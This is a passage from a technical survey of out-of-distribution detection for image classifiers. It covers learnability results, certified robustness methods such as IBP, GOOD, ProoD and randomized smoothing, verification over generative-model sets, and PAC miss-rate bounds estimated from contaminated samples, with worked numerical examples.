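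Ben-David and colleagues' new result is that a learner that must output a region from the original class needs both finite VC dimension and a property they call uniform exterior separability. For any sample and any η, there must be a list of regions that all contain the sample, such that each point outside the intersection lies in at most a fraction η of them. The list's length may depend on η but not on the sample. A learner that picks a region from the list at random then accepts any given negative with probability at most η.

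The earlier argument that a worst-case miss rate must be either 0 or 1 applies to a fixed detector. If the developers choose the detector at random from such a list, its expected miss rate is at most η for every allowed source that does not depend on the choice. This bound does not cover an attacker who can probe the finished detector, because the attacker's inputs can depend on which detector was chosen. Ben-David and colleagues also show that some classes are learnable only with this kind of randomness, and that finite VC dimension is not enough even for non-uniform learning.

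Lee and colleagues get a much more positive result by adding information about the negatives. They assume that developers can sample from a reference distribution R, and that the mixture of positives and negatives gives any set of inputs A a probability of at most R(A)^(1/q)/σ, where σ and q are known constants. Every class with finite VC dimension is then learnable. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of examples needed is (V + ln(1/δ))/(εσ)^(2q), where V is the VC dimension.

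With q = 1, the assumption is essentially the bound Q(A) ≤ M · R(A) from the first section, applied to the whole mixture. It is fairly mild when R is broad. For example, it holds with σ = 1/2 if half of R is the true mixture and the other half is irrelevant. But it also requires that anything R never produces has probability zero in use. A large collection of web photographs might serve as R for aeroplanes but would be a poor choice for the effects of a new kind of lens damage.

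Developers could also learn more by choosing inputs to ask about, for instance by generating an image and having a person say whether it is in-distribution (ID). *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026) studies learning from positive examples with such queries. More classes are learnable this way than from positive examples alone, but fewer than from ordinary labelled data. The queries help because their answers can identify negatives, which are not ID data.

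### Do benchmarks have the required structure?

OOD detectors do well on many benchmarks, even though the theorems show that detection is often impossible. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that the distributions in these benchmarks happen to have helpful properties, such as a gap between ID and OOD data, and that benchmarks test something like the average case, whereas the theorems cover the worst domain an adversary could choose. Fang and colleagues similarly argue that detection is learnable for images when the OOD images differ clearly from the ID images in both content and style.

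This is plausible for some far-OOD datasets, but a gap alone explains little, because any two finite sets of different images are some distance apart. The ball method works only if the gap exceeds the distance from a typical new ID photograph to its nearest training photograph. Otherwise, the detector must flag most ID inputs to avoid misses. Garov and Chaudhuri name ImageNet and ImageNet-O as a benchmark with geometric separation but do not measure the gap.

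The oracle experiments of Li and colleagues also give little reason to expect that network features cleanly separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri acknowledge that their theory generally falls short of explaining why practical methods succeed across different applications.

Practical detectors can depend on unstated assumptions of this kind. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) derives ways of reshaping a network's features to make OOD inputs easier to detect and finds that different assumptions about the OOD distribution lead to different reshaping methods. This fits Fang and colleagues' conclusion that developers should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

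Garov and Chaudhuri propose that an average-case theory might come closer to practice, but it would need a distribution over domains. Choosing that distribution raises the same difficulty as treating benchmark datasets as a random sample of OOD sources.

Their other proposal is to let the detector use batches of unlabelled inputs that arrive after deployment. These do contain information about Q, and with a suitable assumption about their source they can support a bound on misses. Without such an assumption, a stream that includes a new kind of input could come either from an ID source that has drifted harmlessly or from the old ID source with outliers mixed in. A detector that learns to accept the new inputs is right in the first case but misses the outliers in the second. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that common heuristics for making such adaptation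 more robust, such as selecting which inputs to learn from or resetting the model, have no guarantees.

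## Certificates modelled on those for adversarial examples

A certificate proves by computation that one trained network has a property for every input in a stated set, whereas the learnability theorems concern what a training procedure can achieve across many distributions. Researchers first developed certificates for classifiers facing adversarial examples. Several groups have since adapted them to OOD detection and describe the result as "guaranteed" or "provable" detection.

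### The guarantee for a single photograph

Suppose a classifier correctly gives a photograph x the label y, "cat". The adversarial guarantee is that every x′ within distance ε of x also gets the label y. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, state it in terms of the network's raw class scores f:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, f_y(x′) > f_i(x′) for every class i other than y.

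The distance here is the maximum norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.01 means that every pixel value can change at once by up to two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The set of allowed pictures is called a "ball" around x, though in this norm it has the shape of a cube.

Failing to find a bad x′ does not prove that none exists. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a handwritten eight. A standard attack, run for 200 steps from each of 10 random starting points, found no alteration within radius 0.1 that changed the label. An exhaustive search then found one that the network classified as a two.

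Deciding exactly whether the guarantee holds is NP-hard, so an exact verifier can need time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Faster verifiers compute a bound instead. A good enough bound proves that the guarantee holds, but otherwise the verifier can't determine whether it does.

### Interval bound propagation on a small network

The simplest such bound comes from interval bound propagation (IBP), which pushes a lower and an upper limit through the network one layer at a time. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

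h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5).

Let h₂ be the score for "cat" and h₁ the score for "dog". At the input (0.6, 0.4), h₁ is 0.2 and h₂ is 0.5, so the network answers "cat" with a margin of 0.3. To certify this answer for ε = 0.05:

1. The inputs can vary over x₁ ∈ [0.55, 0.65] and x₂ ∈ [0.35, 0.45].
2. The difference x₁ − x₂ is smallest when x₁ is smallest and x₂ largest, which gives the range [0.10, 0.30]. In the same way, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 lies in [0.40, 0.60].
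3. Both ranges are positive, so replacing negative values by 0 leaves them as they are.
4. The cat score exceeds the dog score by at least 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10.

The margin is positive for every allowed input, so the certificate holds.

With ε = 0.1 the same steps give h₁ ∈ [0, 0.4] and h₂ ∈ [0.3, 0.7], and the lower limit on the margin falls to −0.1. The proof fails even though the answer is still "cat" everywhere in the ball, where the margin equals 2x₂ − 0.5 and never drops below 0.1. IBP combines the lowest cat score, which requires x₁ = 0.5, with the highest dog score, which requires x₁ = 0.7. It keeps a separate range for each unit and ignores how the units vary together, and the error usually grows with each layer.

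Gowal and colleagues dealt with this by putting the bound into the training loss, so that the network learns weights for which the bound is tight. Computing the limits takes about as much computation as running the network twice. With a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, their method still could not verify a correct answer for 67.96% of the test images, though this was a large improvement on the previous best of 78.22%. The method that Melis and colleagues published in June 2026 still trains with interval bounds, combined with adversarial examples. For Euclidean distance, other families of methods lead, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026).

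### GOOD: low confidence in a ball around an OOD image

A certificate for adversarial examples proves that the classifier's label stays the same throughout a ball around an input, but a cat-dog classifier has no correct label for an aeroplane. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) presents a method, GOOD, which instead proves that the classifier's confidence, its highest class probability, stays low throughout a ball around a given OOD image. The detector flags inputs with low confidence.

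For each pair of classes k and l, IBP gives an upper limit u_kl on how far the score of k can exceed the score of l anywhere in the ball, with u_kk = 0. Since class probabilities depend only on these differences,

highest confidence in the ball ≤ the largest value, over classes k, of 1 / Σ_l exp(−u_kl).

Suppose the input (0.6, 0.4) in the small network was really an aeroplane. With ε = 0.05, the cat score can exceed the dog score by at most 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50, so the probability of "cat" is at most 1/(1 + e^−0.5), or 0.622. The probability of "dog" is at most 0.475. If the detector flags every input with a confidence below 0.7, the calculation proves that it flags every input in the ball.

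An ordinary network would give useless limits, so GOOD also trains on OOD images and penalises high limits around them. Bitterwolf and colleagues drew these images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large web collection. They removed the CIFAR images, but other pictures of CIFAR-10's classes remained. Training for low confidence on those pictures also lowered confidence on real CIFAR-10 images. They therefore trained variants that penalise high limits only for the easiest OOD images in each batch, such as the easiest 80% in GOOD₈₀. For the rest, these variants penalise only high confidence on the unaltered image.

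For one photograph of a chimpanzee, GOOD₈₀ guarantees that no alteration within radius 0.01 raises the confidence in any CIFAR-10 class above 22.7%. The highest class confidence can never be below 10%, since there are ten classes. A model trained with Outlier Exposure, which trains for low confidence on OOD images without certifying anything, also had low confidence on the original photograph, but an attack within the same radius made the model overconfident.

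To summarise a whole dataset, the paper reports a guaranteed AUROC. This is the probability that a random ID image has higher confidence than the proven upper limit on confidence within the ball around a random OOD image. The true worst-case AUROC lies between the guaranteed AUROC and the AUROC measured under an actual attack.

Networks trained with GOOD were nearly as accurate as the same networks with ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 both reached 90.1%, whereas a classifier with IBP certificates on its ID images had reached only 71.2% at a slightly smaller radius. The difference makes sense because certifying ID images requires predictions to stay stable around the same images the network must tell apart, such as cats and dogs, while GOOD only requires low confidence around OOD images.

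### CCU: low confidence far from the data

The year before, Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, had taken on a different failure. Networks built from the common ReLU units, like the small one above, almost always become arbitrarily confident as an input moves away from the training data. Their method, CCU, estimates one density for ID inputs and another for OOD inputs, each as a mixture of Gaussians. It then mixes the classifier's probability with the uninformative value 1/M, where M is the number of classes:

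probability of class y = w · (classifier's probability of y) + (1 − w)/M.

The weight w is the estimated probability that the input is in-distribution. Training keeps the out-of-distribution Gaussians wider than the in-distribution ones, so w shrinks to zero as the input moves farther from the training data.

Suppose ID and OOD inputs are one-dimensional and equally common, and both densities are centred at 0, with standard deviations of 1 for ID and 2 for OOD. With two classes, the highest possible confidence is 0.83 at the centre, 0.53 at a distance of 3 and 0.502 at a distance of 4, whatever confidence the classifier itself assigns.

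The theorem in the paper gives an explicit distance from the training data beyond which confidence must be close to 1/M. It therefore covers a whole region rather than just the surroundings of individual OOD examples, which makes it closer in form to a guarantee about "all OOD inputs" than anything in GOOD. However, pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, which limits how far an image can be from the data and therefore how much of that region images can reach. Bitterwolf and colleagues also note that CCU gives no meaningful guarantees around images that resemble the ID data.

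Meinke and Hein also derived certificates for balls, using a distance adapted to the data instead of the maximum norm. For each ID dataset, they took 200 images of uniform noise and attacked nine other detectors within the balls around those images where CCU guarantees a confidence of at most 1.1/M. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the attack succeeded against seven of the nine around every noise image, finding a picture with a more ID-like score than the median ID image. CCU rules this out by construction, and its classification error was 5.8%, against 5.6% for an ordinary network. The attacks exposed a weakness in the other detectors, but the certified pictures all look like noise. When Bitterwolf and colleagues computed CCU's guarantees for balls in the maximum norm, the guaranteed AUROC was 0 on every OOD dataset, including noise.

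### ProoD: a certified detector beside an ordinary classifier

GOOD's bounds become loose in deep networks, which restricts it to shallow ones with lower accuracy. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoided this by dividing the work. Their system, ProoD, reuses the mixing formula of CCU, but the weight w now comes from a small network that they train with IBP to separate ID from OOD images. The classifier can be any network. Since its own probabilities never exceed 1, the confidence for K classes is at most

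1/K + (K − 1)/K · (the highest w in the ball).

With ten classes, if IBP proves that w stays below 0.2, confidence stays below 0.28, even if an attacker completely controls the classifier's output.

The table gives some results for GOOD and ProoD. GOOD₁₀₀ applies the penalty to all OOD training images. The figure in brackets is the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network in the same experiment.

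| Method and ID data | Radius | Accuracy on ID data | OOD data | AUROC, unaltered | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD₁₀₀, house numbers (SVHN) | 0.03 | 96.3% (95.5%) | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.981 |
| GOOD₁₀₀, handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.3 | 98.7% (99.4%) | handwritten letters | 0.990 | 0.033 |
| GOOD₈₀, CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 90.1% (90.1%) | CIFAR-100 | 0.856 | 0.423 |
| ProoD, CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 95.0% (95.0%) | CIFAR-100 | 0.898 | 0.461 |
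| ProoD, CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 77.2% (77.4%) | CIFAR-10 | 0.766 | 0.173 |
| ProoD, nine types of animal from ImageNet | 0.01 | 97.3% (96.3%) | aircraft | 0.998 | 0.674 |

The last row is close to the running example for this subject, an animal classifier that is shown aeroplanes. On unaltered photographs, the classifier almost never ranks an aircraft above an animal. If each pixel value may be changed by up to 0.01, the proof guarantees the correct ranking for about two thirds of the animal-aircraft pairs. An attack lowered the AUROC to 0.679, so the proven lower bound of 0.674 is nearly exact, and a better verifier could raise it by at most 0.005. A larger improvement would require a different network.

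Several of the guarantees are below 0.5. The random score from the first section has an AUROC of 0.5 under every attack, because an attacker cannot influence it. ProoD is clearly the better detector on unaltered images, but a guarantee of 0.461 does not rule out that it performs worse than the random score under attack.

This guarantee is still more than uncertified defences can offer. ATOM, a detector trained on adversarially altered OOD images, had nearly perfect published results under attacks of up to 8/255. Meinke and colleagues used stronger attacks at the smaller radius of 0.01 and cut the AUROC of its published CIFAR-10 model from 0.996 to 0.086, with house numbers as the OOD images.

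A developer has to choose a threshold, however, and the usual one accepts 95% of ID images. At that threshold, Meinke and colleagues found no non-trivial bound on the miss rate for ProoD or any other method of the time. The threshold has to be low enough to accept ID images on which the classifier is rather unsure, and the proven upper limits on confidence for OOD images were not below it. The aircraft detector can therefore have a guaranteed AUROC of 0.674 without any guarantee that its miss rate at this threshold is below 100%.

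### DISTRO and randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing, which needs no interval bounds, averages the classifier's outputs over many copies of the input, each with Gaussian noise added. With noise of standard deviation σ, moving the input by a Euclidean distance r changes any averaged class probability by at most √(2/π) · r/σ. For σ = 0.12 and r = 0.03, the limit is 0.20, so moving an aeroplane image that far cannot raise its smoothed confidence from 0.3 to above 0.5. But 0.03 is a small distance, since changing all 3,072 values of a 32 × 32 colour image by 0.01 moves it by 0.55.

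*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to certify existing detectors without retraining them. It also introduces DISTRO, which puts a denoising model in front of ProoD's classifier. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, DISTRO kept an accuracy of 95.5% and raised the average AUROC under maximum-norm attacks from 0.642 to 0.832. That improvement is empirical, and the guaranteed AUROC in the maximum norm, which comes from ProoD's small network, stayed at 0.595.

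The paper also reports a much higher guaranteed AUROC for Euclidean distance, 0.890 against 0.524 for ProoD. The 0.890 should not count as a guarantee. The theorem behind it covers only inputs whose smoothed confidence p exceeds 1/2, and limits the confidence nearby to p + √(2/π) · Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A working detector gives OOD inputs low confidence, which is where the theorem does not apply. Once p passes about 0.66, the limit is above 1 and excludes nothing. When p is 1/2 or less, Franco and colleagues assign the image a confidence of 0, the best possible result for an OOD image, although they have proved nothing about it. They also use upper limits for the ID images, which overstates the model's confidence on them.

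The flaw looks repairable. Franco and colleagues believe that the slow-change property fails when p is 1/2 or less, but their proof does not use the assumption that p is above 1/2. With a fixed radius, the property would give a valid limit for every OOD image, as it did for the aeroplane above.

One bound on the miss rate in their tables improves on the conclusion of Meinke and colleagues. For GOOD₈₀ on CIFAR-10, the guaranteed miss rate at the usual threshold averages 72% over OOD datasets that include two kinds of synthetic noise, compared with 100% for ProoD and DISTRO. Another entry must be wrong, because it gives a retrained version of ATOM a guaranteed AUROC of 0.976, yet an attack of the same size reduces the AUROC to 0.628, which a valid guarantee would rule out.

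### Later work

*Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) applied smoothing to a detector of faulty products and certified the detector's AUROC at several radii. The method's main limitation is specific to detection. The noise has to stay weak, because stronger noise can hide the anomaly itself. For example, noise strong enough to certify a large radius would hide a faint scratch on a bottle.

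*Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) gives the smoothed classifier an extra output, "uncertain", and certifies that a small change to the input will not turn one confident output into a different confident output. In the OOD test, the classifier returned "uncertain" more often on 200 CIFAR-100 pictures of telephones and keyboards than on CIFAR-10 images. This result was observed for only those two classes of object, and the certificate does not cover it.

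Some methods for defending OOD detectors against attack still had no certificate in 2026. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) introduces one such method, ROSS, which computes an existing score on 25 noisy copies of the input and combines the median with a measure of how much the scores vary across the copies. The paper tests ROSS on CIFAR-10 with attacks designed to make OOD images look ID. At a radius of 8/255, a plain confidence score had an AUROC of 0.038 and a miss rate of 99.99%, while the best version of ROSS had an AUROC of 0.588 and a miss rate of 82%. At 2/255, that version had an AUROC of 0.810 and a miss rate of 51%.

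This is a clear gain over the older scores, but half of the OOD images still go undetected at the smaller radius. The attack in these tests followed the gradient of the original score, so one that targeted the smoothed score might succeed more often. After what happened to ATOM, I would treat the figures as upper limits on performance under attack.

### Where the analogy fails

Certified accuracy and its OOD counterpart look alike when written out:

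- Certified accuracy is the probability, for a labelled image (x, y) drawn from P, that the classifier answers y throughout the ball around x.
- The certified detection rate is the probability, for an image z drawn from Q, that the detector flags the whole ball around z.

Both kinds of certificate cover the worst case inside each ball, and both are averaged over the balls' centres. For adversarial examples, the centres come from P, the same distribution as the inputs the classifier will receive in use. The centres for out-of-distribution detection come from a dataset that somebody chose, so the average holds only for Q, the distribution that dataset represents, and has the same limits as any other benchmark result.

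The ball extends the guarantee slightly beyond Q. If the detector flags the entire ball around 90% of the images from Q, it misses at most 10% of the inputs from any source that takes images from Q and alters each pixel value by at most ε, whoever chooses the alterations. This bounds misses for a family of sources, which the benchmark figures earlier could not do. The family is narrow, because moving a camera slightly usually changes many pixel values by far more than 0.01.

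Bitterwolf and colleagues write that their guarantees "generalize" to OOD datasets the network never saw in training. The trained network tends to have low limits around new OOD images too, but there is no proof in advance that it will on the next dataset. The researchers find out by computing the limits on images they have already collected and labelled as OOD.

Taking the worst case over the centres as well would remove the dependence on Q. A guarantee against misses has to control this overall worst case, like the worst miss rate in the first section. Meinke and colleagues consider it for AUROC but set it aside as "uninteresting", since one OOD image with high confidence would bring the result close to zero. They are right that it would make a poor benchmark, because nearly every detector would score the same.

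The centre of an adversarial ball also supplies the label. If a person has labelled a photograph "cat", a picture that differs from it by 0.01 per pixel is still a cat, so one human judgement settles the correct answer for an enormous number of pictures. The set of all OOD inputs has no central example whose status the others could inherit. Someone has to judge an image of an aeroplane, then one of a boat, then an infrared image of a cat, and each judgement applies only within the ball around that image.

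Covering everything with such balls is not feasible. A ball of radius 0.01 in the maximum norm is a cube with sides of 0.02, so it takes 50 of them to span each of the 3,072 dimensions of a 32 × 32 colour image, and

50^3072 ≈ 10^5219

to cover the whole space. GOOD trained on about 50 million OOD images. Even if every one of them had a perfect certificate, the balls would fill less than one part in 10^5211 of the volume.

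Volume exaggerates the problem, because nearly all of that space looks like static and doesn't need a separate certificate for each patch. A single proof can also cover far more than one small ball. A ball of radius 0.5 around a uniformly grey picture contains every possible image, so a verifier could in principle bound the confidence over all images at once. But no useful detector could satisfy a low bound there, because the ball includes the cats and dogs it should accept. The calculation therefore rules out certifying OOD inputs one neighbourhood at a time, but a proof about a large set remains possible if someone can describe a set that excludes the cats and dogs.

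Existing certificates establish that if the detector already flags a particular OOD image, it will keep flagging that image under small changes. This matters when an attacker starts from a known kind of OOD image and tries to get it past the detector with invisible edits. The certificates don't help when the detector accepts an unaltered picture of an aeroplane. The computation then returns a high limit on confidence, as it does for a cat, so the developers cannot use the limit to tell the two pictures apart.

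### Giving the verifier a set of OOD inputs to search

A full counterpart to the adversarial guarantee would be a proof that

s(x) > τ for every x in O,

where s is the detector's score, τ its threshold and O the set of OOD inputs that matter. Existing verifiers can already handle statements of this form. Gowal and colleagues define the task for any set of inputs around a given one, and a small ball is merely the usual choice. The proof needs a description of O that a machine can read, and a verifier that can search all of it in a reasonable time.

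The first requirement is the harder one. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) explains that VNN-LIB, a standard format for verification problems, lets engineers set limits on each input and output of a network. It is easy to write "every pixel value is between 0.3 and 0.4" in this format, but hard to write "the picture contains an aeroplane". *AutoSpec* (2024), which generates specifications automatically, describes the need to write them by hand as a general limit on neural-network verification.

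Generative models can describe sets of realistic images. In *VeriFlow*, Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024) use a flow, an invertible network that turns simple random numbers into images. They restrict its layers so that the images above a given density correspond exactly to a flat-sided ball in the space of random numbers, which a verifier can express as linear constraints. The verifier can then try to prove a property for, say, the most typical 95% of images under the model. Their example property is that a digit classifier should be confident whenever it answers 0 or 9. An ordinary verifier found counterexamples that were meaningless noise. When the search was restricted to typical images, it found counterexamples from within the data distribution, which are more informative about failures in use.

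VeriFlow uses the flow to keep a verifier inside the typical region, but for OOD detection the verifier would have to search outside it. Abu Zaid and colleagues also define this outside set, as the inputs whose density is at or below a threshold. If the region is a ball in the maximum norm, the outside set for 32 × 32 colour images consists of 6,144 overlapping pieces, because each of the 3,072 random numbers can go above or below its range. Each piece has a simple linear description, so a verifier could in principle search them one by one.

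The proof might be hard to compute, but a more serious problem is that it could be trivial. A detector that flags every image of low density under the flow satisfies the specification by definition. It would still miss every OOD image to which the flow wrongly assigns a high density, as the generative model trained on clothes did to handwritten digits. Meinke and Hein avoided flows and similar models for this reason and used cruder Gaussian mixtures, whose behaviour far from the data they could control. Any error in the fitted density would change which images the proof covers, in addition to the problems with using density to define O at all.

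Another possibility is to describe O by a few parameters of a scene. The 2025 work on vehicle controllers verifies a network that steers from images. Its specifications are defined over a latent space, in which a short list of numbers represents a picture. One of its safety requirements is that the controller always turns right when the image indicates a right turn. The same approach could work for a detector. Given a program that draws aeroplanes from any angle, at any distance and in any light, a verifier could try to prove that the detector flags everything the program draws within given ranges of those parameters. A successful proof would cover infinitely many images of aeroplanes without using balls around individual photographs.

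The proof would be about drawn aeroplanes. To extend it to photographs, the developers would need to include a margin of ε around every drawn picture in the verification, then show that each real photograph of an aeroplane lies within ε of some drawn one. They can check this for photographs they have, but that again bounds the failures only for the source they sampled. Connecting a learned representation to the real system is also difficult outside images. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) reports that no earlier method had verified a system in a learned latent space with correctness guarantees for both the translation of the specification and the learned dynamics.

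Scene parameters suit hazards that people can name and model, such as snow, glare or aeroplanes over a runway, and a proof of this kind would be useful for those hazards. But a program that draws aeroplanes does not cover drones, and nobody can write a program that draws a product that does not exist yet.

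## Bounds that assume a fixed source of OOD inputs

A statistical bound on missed detections uses collected OOD inputs instead of a description of O. For example, nobody can draw a product that does not exist yet, but pictures of it appear in the data once people start using it. The bound covers only one source of OOD inputs, Q, and holds only while Q stays the same.

*Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a classifier that identifies insects in freshwater samples. Scientists can train it on the species they know, but every new sample will also contain some insects of other species. There are no labelled examples of these other species, but there are plenty of unlabelled ones, and the scientists may know roughly how common they are.

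### Recovering the miss rate from a mixture

The method starts with a detector that already gives every input a score. It then needs a clean sample from P, an unlabelled sample in which a fraction α of the inputs come from Q, and the value of α. Let F_0(τ), F_m(τ) and F_a(τ) be the shares of ID inputs, mixture inputs and OOD inputs that score at most τ. (The subscript in F_a stands for "alien", the paper's word for OOD.) The detector accepts inputs that score at most τ, so F_a(τ) is the miss rate at that threshold. The mixture consists of ID and OOD inputs in known proportions:

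F_m(τ) = (1 − α) · F_0(τ) + α · F_a(τ).

Solving for the miss rate gives

F_a(τ) = (F_m(τ) − (1 − α) · F_0(τ)) / α.

Suppose OOD inputs make up 10% of the mixture (α = 0.1), and a threshold accepts 90% of the clean cats and dogs and 81.5% of the mixture. The accepted cats and dogs make up 0.9 × 0.90 = 81% of the mixture, so the remaining 0.5% must be accepted OOD inputs. The detector therefore misses 0.5 / 10 = 5% of the OOD inputs, and we can calculate this without labelling any of them.

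The algorithm applies the formula to the two samples:

1. Compute the scores of all inputs in both samples.
2. For each observed score u, find the share of each sample that scores at most u, and use the formula to estimate F_a(u).
3. Choose the largest u whose estimated miss rate is at most a target q. The largest is best because higher thresholds cause fewer false alarms.

Dividing by α magnifies sampling errors. If the mixture sample happened to show 82.5% accepted instead of 81.5%, the estimated miss rate would be 15% instead of 5%. Liu and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives a sample size that keeps this under control. If the score distributions are continuous and each sample contains

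n > ½ · ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) · (1/ε)² · ((2 − α)/α)²

inputs, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true miss rate is at most q + ε. The proof uses a standard inequality for the largest gap between a sample's distribution and the true one. To know F_a to within ε, the developers have to know both F_0 and F_m to within αε/(2 − α), which is about 0.26 percentage points for α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05.

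With δ = ε = 0.05, the formula requires about 315,000 samples of each kind for α = 0.1 and about 35 million for α = 0.01. Even then, a target of q = 0.05 only guarantees a miss rate of at most 10%. One way to guarantee 5% is to set q and ε to 0.025 each, which quadruples the number of samples required.

The sample must be this large mostly because its inputs aren't labeled as in-distribution or OOD. If someone had picked out the OOD inputs, about 740 of them would be enough, by the same inequality, to determine F_a to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The mixture of 315,000 inputs contains about 31,500 OOD inputs.

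### How the method performed

Liu and colleagues first tested the algorithm on artificial nine-dimensional data, with a target of catching 98% of OOD inputs. With α = 0.01 and 100 inputs in each sample, it caught 71.0% on average, which is unsurprising because the mixture contained about one OOD input. With 10,000 inputs per sample, it caught 93.2% for α = 0.01 and 97.5% for α = 0.1.

These samples are far smaller than the theorem requires, so the shortfalls do not contradict it. The theorem is also conservative. In the last case, 95 of 100 runs reached a detection rate that the theorem guarantees only with about 862,000 inputs per sample.

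They then tested the algorithm on six datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection for evaluating learning algorithms, treating some classes as ID and the others as OOD. The algorithm came very close to the 95% target on the three datasets with the most data. The false alarm rate ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%, depending on the dataset and on α. *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2022), a longer version of the work, reports a rerun of these experiments with somewhat different data, in which the range widened to between 0.06% and 85.05%.

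The range is wide because the theorem bounds only misses. When α is known, the bound holds for any score, and a poor score only raises the number of false alarms. For the random score from the first section, F_a and F_0 are the same, so a detector that catches 95% of aeroplanes also flags 95% of cats and dogs. Conformal calibration instead controls only the false alarm rate.

### Where the value of α comes from

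Developers rarely know α exactly, but an upper bound α′ is enough if, at every threshold, the detector accepts at least as large a share of ID inputs as of mixture inputs. Liu and colleagues call such a detector admissible. With α′, the formula overestimates the miss rate, so the algorithm chooses a lower, safer threshold.

They expect most reasonable detectors to be admissible, but the generative model that scored handwritten digits as more ordinary than clothes would not be admissible. Developers can at least look for such a failure, because the condition compares F_0 with F_m and developers have samples of both.

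A loose upper bound on α can cause many more false alarms. On the UCI datasets, overestimating α by 0.002 to 0.010 raised the detection rate by 0.01 to 0.05, but raised the false-alarm rate by 0.01 to 0.336.

Underestimating α is worse for safety. In the earlier example, a developer who believed α was 0.09 when it was really 0.1 would calculate a miss rate below zero at a threshold that actually misses 5%. The algorithm would then raise the threshold and miss more.

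Liu and colleagues explain in the longer version of their paper that even perfect knowledge of F_0 and F_m, the distributions behind the two samples, does not determine α, because every value larger than the true one fits equally well. For example, a stream with nine cats and dogs for every aeroplane could also be described as eight cats and dogs for every two OOD inputs, one of which looks exactly like a cat or a dog. *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) had already studied the same combination of clean and contaminated data. According to Liu and colleagues, that paper proved that under a mild condition on P, no useful upper confidence bound on α can be valid for all distributions.

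The bound therefore has to come from someone who knows the application, such as the insect scientists. For developers without such an expert, Liu and colleagues tested nine ways to estimate the smallest α that fits the data. Several did well with enough data, but two tended to underestimate it, and the researchers' own method seriously underestimated it on one dataset. The algorithm may still work well with such an estimate, but the theorem no longer applies.

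### What has to stay fixed

The theorem allows α to change after calibration. The bound on the share of aeroplanes that the detector misses still holds if aeroplanes become twice as common, but not if drones replace them, because that changes Q. A smaller change to Q, such as a larger share of white aeroplanes photographed against cloud, can also invalidate the bound.

Liu and colleagues state that a PAC guarantee on detection assumes that OOD inputs come from a well-defined distribution. They consider this assumption reasonable for the insect survey, but write that such a guarantee makes no sense against an adversary and that another kind is needed. For example, an attacker can repeat one picture that the detector accepts, as in the first section.

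P has to stay fixed as well. Suppose α is still 0.1 and a threshold accepts 90% of the old clean photographs, but a new camera makes cats and dogs look more unusual, so the threshold accepts only 88% of the current clean photographs. If it also misses 15% of OOD inputs, it accepts 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 80.7% of the mixture, and the formula returns a miss rate of −3%. The algorithm counts the additional rejected photographs of cats and dogs as detected OOD inputs.

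### Detectors that update themselves on unlabelled data

Developers can try to handle drift by letting the detector update itself on the inputs it receives. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, July 2026) analyses two ways of doing this and what a certificate for each can cover.

One kind of detector stores inputs it has classified as OOD and gives higher scores to new inputs that resemble them. It stores a fixed share of each batch. OOD inputs often arrive in bursts, so many batches contain none, and the detector then stores the most unusual cats and dogs. This raises the scores of similar cats and dogs, so the detector stores more of them from the next batch.

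Balachandran measured this in 96 combinations of network and dataset. When OOD inputs came in bursts and made up at most 10% of the stream, ID inputs ended up filling more than 90% of the memory. The average AUROC was 0.163 lower than that of the same detector without updates.

The proposed remedy compares each input with a fixed reserve of ID examples to decide whether it enters the memory. This limits both false alarms and the rate at which ID inputs wrongly enter the memory. The limits hold even if an adversary chooses the OOD inputs, because they depend only on how ID inputs compare with the reserve. These limits do not cover missed detections. In a simulated attack that made OOD inputs resemble unusual ID inputs, the false-alarm rate did not change, but the detector caught fewer of the attacker's inputs.

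The second method, CDC, updates only the threshold. This is useful because thresholds calibrated on training data gave an average false-alarm rate of 19.4% when the target was 10%. CDC sets the threshold so that the detector flags a chosen share of the unlabelled stream. If the target is 10% and at most 5% of the stream is OOD, the detector can flag the top 9.5%. Even if every flagged input were ID, the false-alarm rate would be at most 9.5/95, or 10%. This bound holds for any Q, provided its share of the stream stays within the limit. The inputs used for calibration must also be independent draws from the current mixture, and CDC adds a margin for sampling error.

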